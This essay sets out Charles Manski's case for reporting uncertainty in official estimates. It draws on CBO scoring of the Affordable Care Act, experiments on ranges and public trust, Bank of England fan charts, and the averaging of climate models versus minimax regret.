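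In a 1955 essay, Friedman considered whether society needs public schools to give children common values. He wrote that this was "by no means clear" and cited no evidence either way. Manski points out that a defender of public schools could have used the same argument against vouchers.

Drug regulators rely on trials of volunteers who do not know which treatment they are getting. The trials are often too short to measure what matters most, so a trial of a heart drug may record cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Regulators then assume that ordinary patients will respond in much the same way as the volunteers.

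A range would not help with illogical certitude. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation across a population that researchers attribute to genetic differences. Some writers have concluded from high heritability estimates for IQ that social programs can achieve little. The economist Arthur Goldberger replied that eyeglasses would still help people even if genes caused most of the variation in eyesight. A range for heritability would be as irrelevant to decisions about social programs as a single number.

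A 2010 *New York Times* story reported that an outstanding kindergarten teacher was worth about $320,000 a year in students' future earnings, and recommended paying the best teachers more. The researchers had released only conference slides, which did not explain their data and assumptions well enough for anyone to judge the figure.

### The $138 billion score

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, partly to estimate the cost of bills. Its estimate, or score, is the difference between the deficits it expects with the bill and under existing law. The 1974 act calls for figures covering about five years, but the CBO now usually covers ten.

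On March 18, 2010, the CBO's director, Douglas Elmendorf, wrote to the Speaker of the House that the Affordable Care Act and a companion bill would together reduce deficits by an estimated $138 billion over 2010–2019. The 25-page letter gave no measure of uncertainty for this figure and did not document the method behind it.

The $138 billion reduction was a small difference between much larger amounts. According to the *New York Times*, the new insurance coverage would cost $940 billion, so the other provisions had to save or raise $1,078 billion. If coverage had cost 15 percent more and nothing else had changed, the reduction would have disappeared. If coverage could have cost up to 20 percent more or less, the effect would have ranged from a $326 billion reduction in deficits to a $50 billion increase.

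The coverage cost depends on how people respond to the law. The CBO has to predict how many uninsured people will buy insurance, whether employers will keep offering it, and how doctors and hospitals will change what they do. Academic economists have had only limited success estimating such responses after years of work, and the CBO has to do it quickly.

Elmendorf gave a range for the decade after 2019, expecting the law to reduce deficits by 0.25 to 0.5 percent of GDP. He told Congressman Paul Ryan that a year-by-year projection that far ahead would not be meaningful, because people's health, insurance coverage and medical practice could change in ways that are very hard to predict. Manski argues that some of these changes could happen soon after the law passed, so it makes no sense to be certain about the first ten years and uncertain from the eleventh.

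A few days after Elmendorf's letter, former CBO director Douglas Holtz-Eakin wrote that the legislation would increase deficits by $562 billion. His figure was $700 billion from the CBO's, and he also gave no range. He had rejected the CBO's assumptions but had not found an error in its arithmetic.

The CBO said more about uncertainty in 2017, when it estimated that a bill to repeal parts of the law would cut deficits by $337 billion. It warned that the responses of states, insurers, employers, doctors and others were hard to predict, and said it had aimed for the middle of the distribution of possible outcomes, but it did not publish that distribution. In July 2025, it again gave a single headline figure, estimating that the year's main tax and spending law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The CBO has been more open about uncertainty in its economic forecasts, and has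 published ranges for growth and inflation that it expects to contain the actual figures about two-thirds of the time.

### A low score and a high score

Manski proposes that the CBO produce two scores for each bill, a low one and a high one. If the budget process needs a single figure, the CBO can choose a point between them by a fixed convention. He would call the range a sensitivity analysis, not a confidence interval, because the uncertainty comes mainly from not knowing which assumptions are realistic.

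Manski later suggested that the CBO instead report the 10th and 90th percentiles of the distribution it mentioned in 2017. Unlike low and high scores, percentiles require probabilities, and Manski often doubts that researchers have a credible basis for those. But the outcome should fall between these percentiles 80 percent of the time, whereas the meaning of "low" and "high" is unclear unless the CBO also explains which assumptions it considered plausible.

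Either kind of range would be hard to check. A score is a forecast of the difference between the deficit with a law and the deficit without it. After ten years, the government knows what the deficit was, but nobody can observe what it would have been without the law, just as nobody can observe the crime rate a state would have had under another policy.

The CBO would also have to decide how to combine the uncertainties in a bill's provisions. Suppose a bill has ten provisions, and the cost of each could be $10 billion higher or lower than expected. If all the errors go the same way, the total could be off by $100 billion. If the errors are independent and typically about $10 billion each, the total will typically be off by about $32 billion. Assuming independence would be risky, because a change in how employers behave could affect many provisions at once.

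### Why officials prefer one number

Manski retells a story, which he thinks may be apocryphal, about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Holtz-Eakin told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased to receive interval scores. Many economists who advise policymakers believe their clients cannot cope with uncertainty.

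Manski looked in psychology for evidence that people cannot cope with uncertainty and found little. Clinical psychologists study "intolerance of uncertainty" as part of generalized anxiety disorder, which affects between 3 and 7 percent of people at some point in their lives. That low rate is weak evidence about Congress, because a legislator can dislike ranges without having an anxiety disorder. Manski's survey evidence is more relevant. When researchers ask ordinary people for the probabilities of events in their own lives, such as losing a job, most give sensible answers. People are often overconfident in experiments, but they rarely claim to be certain.

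A single number also saves effort, because a decision maker can plan for one future instead of many. Manski worked out when this is reasonable. Suppose results range from 0 to 1, and an official is 90 percent sure that a forecast is right. If it is right, the best policy scores 0.8 and the next best 0.6. The best policy then scores at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average, and no other policy can average more than 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64, so further analysis cannot change the choice. If the official is only 70 percent sure, the first policy might average as little as 0.56 and another as much as 0.72, so further analysis could improve the average result by up to 0.16.

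Planning for one future also rules out some sensible policies. An official who treats a forecast as certain has no reason to pay for more research or to divide people between two programs.

The best argument for a single number is that some rules need one. If a rule forbids bills that add to the deficit, a range from a $326 billion reduction to a $50 billion increase does not settle whether the bill complies. The government also needs one population figure per state to allocate seats in the House of Representatives. Manski accepts that accounting systems need such conventions, but he sees no need to pretend the figures are exact. Under US accounting standards, accountants should make clear that an estimate is an estimate and explain its limitations. The CBO could do the same and still use a $138 billion reduction, the midpoint of that range.

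Benjamin Page, a CBO analyst, wrote in 2005 that a score must by its nature be a single estimate. Manski reads the 1974 act as allowing the CBO to report uncertainty as well. The budget committees of both houses, the CBO and the White House budget office would all have to agree to change the official scoring rules.

Politicians could also abuse ranges, with a bill's supporters quoting one end and its opponents the other. Manski concedes that members of Congress have conflicting aims, and that giving such a group more information can lead to worse decisions. He thinks it is an open question whether this applies to scores. The exact scores of 2010 did not prevent a dispute, because Holtz-Eakin produced a rival number. With a published range, the argument would at least start from the assumptions that separate the two ends.

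Other agencies also have reasons to prefer single numbers. The economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1963 that statistical offices feared losing funding if they raised doubts about their own work. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has explained that it features single figures for GDP because most users prefer them. The bureau's first estimate comes out a month after the quarter ends and fills gaps in the data by extrapolating trends, so it is partly a forecast. A credible range for this estimate would be easy to calculate, because the bureau revises its figures as data arrive. If future revisions are like past ones, the past revisions show how far off the first figure is likely to be.

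### Do ranges reduce trust?

CBO scores are among the few statistics that members of both parties do not dispute, as Manski wrote in a VoxEU column. Officials may reasonably worry that publishing ranges would put that trust at risk.

Psychologists have tested how ranges affect trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues gave 1,122 people short texts containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate, 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

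Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). They then tested 2,309 people in Britain, half of whom read a forecast of deaths for the coming week. The table shows how much trust differed from that of people who saw only the estimate, in points on a seven-point scale.

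| Experiment | Addition to the estimate | Trust in the number | Trust in the people behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | Range | −0.21 | +0.03 |
| | Sentence | −1.01 | −0.36 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Range | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| | Sentence | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | Range | +0.11 | No significant change |
| | Sentence | −0.36 | No significant change |

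The fall of 0.15 points was the only statistically significant effect of adding a range. A vague sentence reduced trust more in every experiment, although it expressed no more uncertainty than the range. The CBO's verbal warning in 2017 was similarly vague, so adding numbers might have reduced trust in the agency less than words alone.

In the British study, the forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. People considered it more uncertain than an estimate for the past week but trusted it about as much. Of these tests, this is the closest to an official forecast, although deaths one week ahead are much easier to forecast than deficits ten years ahead.

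Trust also depends on how the range is presented. When van der Bles and colleagues told people that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" had almost no effect on trust. Giving only the range lowered trust in the number by about half a point. Neither format significantly lowered trust in the civil servants responsible. Manski's proposal to publish a central figure with the two ends is therefore probably safer than publishing the ends alone.

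The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the 3.9 percent rate considered the figure slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers.

Average reactions to ranges can hide disagreement. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25 to 49 percent of participants in earlier studies thought ranges made officials seem honest and competent, while 8 to 20 percent thought they made officials seem dishonest or incompetent. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a later review, finds mostly positive or neutral effects, but notes that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. That could be a problem for Manski's ranges, which are often wide.

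In trials reported in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, a margin of error combined with plain language lowered trust in health information in Norway, while the drop in the United States was smaller and not statistically significant. Participants who learned about the uncertainty were less likely to say they would wear glasses as protection against COVID-19. People have good reason to be less willing to act on weaker evidence, though a government that wants to persuade them may dislike this result.

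These studies measured trust right after people read a number. They did not test what happens when a confident forecast turns out to be wrong, which is the danger Manski thinks the CBO should act to prevent.

### Fan charts and the Bank of England

The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as fan charts in 1996. A fan chart shows the likely path of inflation surrounded by shaded bands, which widen as the forecast looks further ahead. British ministries must also give a central estimate with upper and lower limits for the costs and benefits of proposed laws. Manski says he does not know why Britain accepts such ranges when Washington resists them.

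*Anchors aweigh*, a paper on the Bank's website, reports an experiment that compared fan charts with single-number forecasts among 1,600 people in Britain over four rounds of forecasts and outcomes. At first, people's expectations stayed slightly closer to the forecast when they saw only a single number. After the forecasts proved wrong, expectations drifted away, especially when inflation had moved further from the Bank's target. The drift was much smaller among people who had seen a fan chart. This is direct evidence for Manski's view that admitting uncertainty protects a forecaster's reputation later, although an experiment cannot reproduce years of high inflation.

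British inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022. A year earlier, the Bank of England had expected a peak of about 5 percent. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In 2024, he recommended that it stop publishing fan charts, which he thought had weak conceptual foundations and received little public attention. He also recommended that it publish alternative scenarios and continue to communicate uncertainty.

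The Bank has since used scenarios. In one from May 2025, uncertainty made households spend less, and in another, inflation was more persistent than expected. Other forecasters have kept fan charts, including the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London, which uses them in *Communicating Uncertainty* (2026).

Manski has praised fan charts, but they are open to one of his own objections. He criticizes an online tool from the US National Cancer Institute that gives a woman an exact probability of developing breast cancer. Doctors may recommend preventive treatment if her five-year risk is above 1.7 percent, yet the tool omits the confidence intervals from the underlying research, some of which are wide. A fan chart can also convey too much certainty if the forecaster has no good basis for the probabilities in its bands.

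Scenarios are closer to the method Manski and Nagin used in Utah, because each one shows what follows from a stated assumption. But two scenarios do not set limits on what can happen, and without probabilities readers may not know how seriously to take them. A central bank can publish both bands and scenarios, using past errors to set the width of the bands and scenarios to explain what might make those errors a poor guide.

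### One path from many climate models

Manski considers climate science unusually open about uncertainty, especially in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But he objects to how researchers usually combine climate models, which cannot be ranked using the historical record. Most studies average the models' projections into a single path for each emissions scenario, partly because modelers believe policymakers need one.

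The other reason is that the average has matched past climate better than the individual models do on average. As in the earlier example with two models, part of this gain is guaranteed by algebra. For any set of forecasts,

average squared error of the models = squared error of their average + spread of the models around their average

The spread is the average squared distance of the models from their own mean. Whatever the climate does, the mean's squared error is lower than the models' average squared error by exactly this amount, so the gain is larger when the models disagree more. Averaging may also cancel real errors, but showing that requires comparing the mean with the best single model or another benchmark.

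Averaging can also lead to a worse decision. In the invented example below, two models predict warming under a moderate and an aggressive climate policy. Model A predicts 2 degrees under the moderate policy and 1.5 under the aggressive one, and model B predicts 4 and 2.5. The damage in trillions of dollars equals the square of the warming in degrees, and the aggressive policy costs $5.5 trillion more than the moderate one.

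| Policy | Total cost if A is right | Total cost if B is right | Total cost on the averaged path | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4 | 16 | 9 | 4.25 |
| Aggressive | 7.75 | 11.75 | 9.5 | 3.75 |

A planner who sees only the averaged path, with 3 degrees of warming under the moderate policy and 2 under the aggressive one, chooses the moderate policy. That path leaves out the possibility of 4 degrees, where damage is far greater. A planner who uses minimax regret, which limits how far the result can fall short of the best one available, chooses the aggressive policy.

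In 2021, Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio applied minimax regret to climate policy. They ran the projections of several climate models through an integrated assessment model, which weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

Like minimax regret, a Bayesian approach avoids the mistake in the example, because it calculates the damage under each model before averaging. A Bayesian who considered the two models equally likely would get an expected cost of 10 for the moderate policy and 9.75 for the aggressive one, and would therefore also choose the aggressive policy. If model A had a probability above 53 percent, the Bayesian would choose the moderate policy instead. If the historical record cannot rank the models, it can hardly establish whether that probability is 50 or 55 percent.
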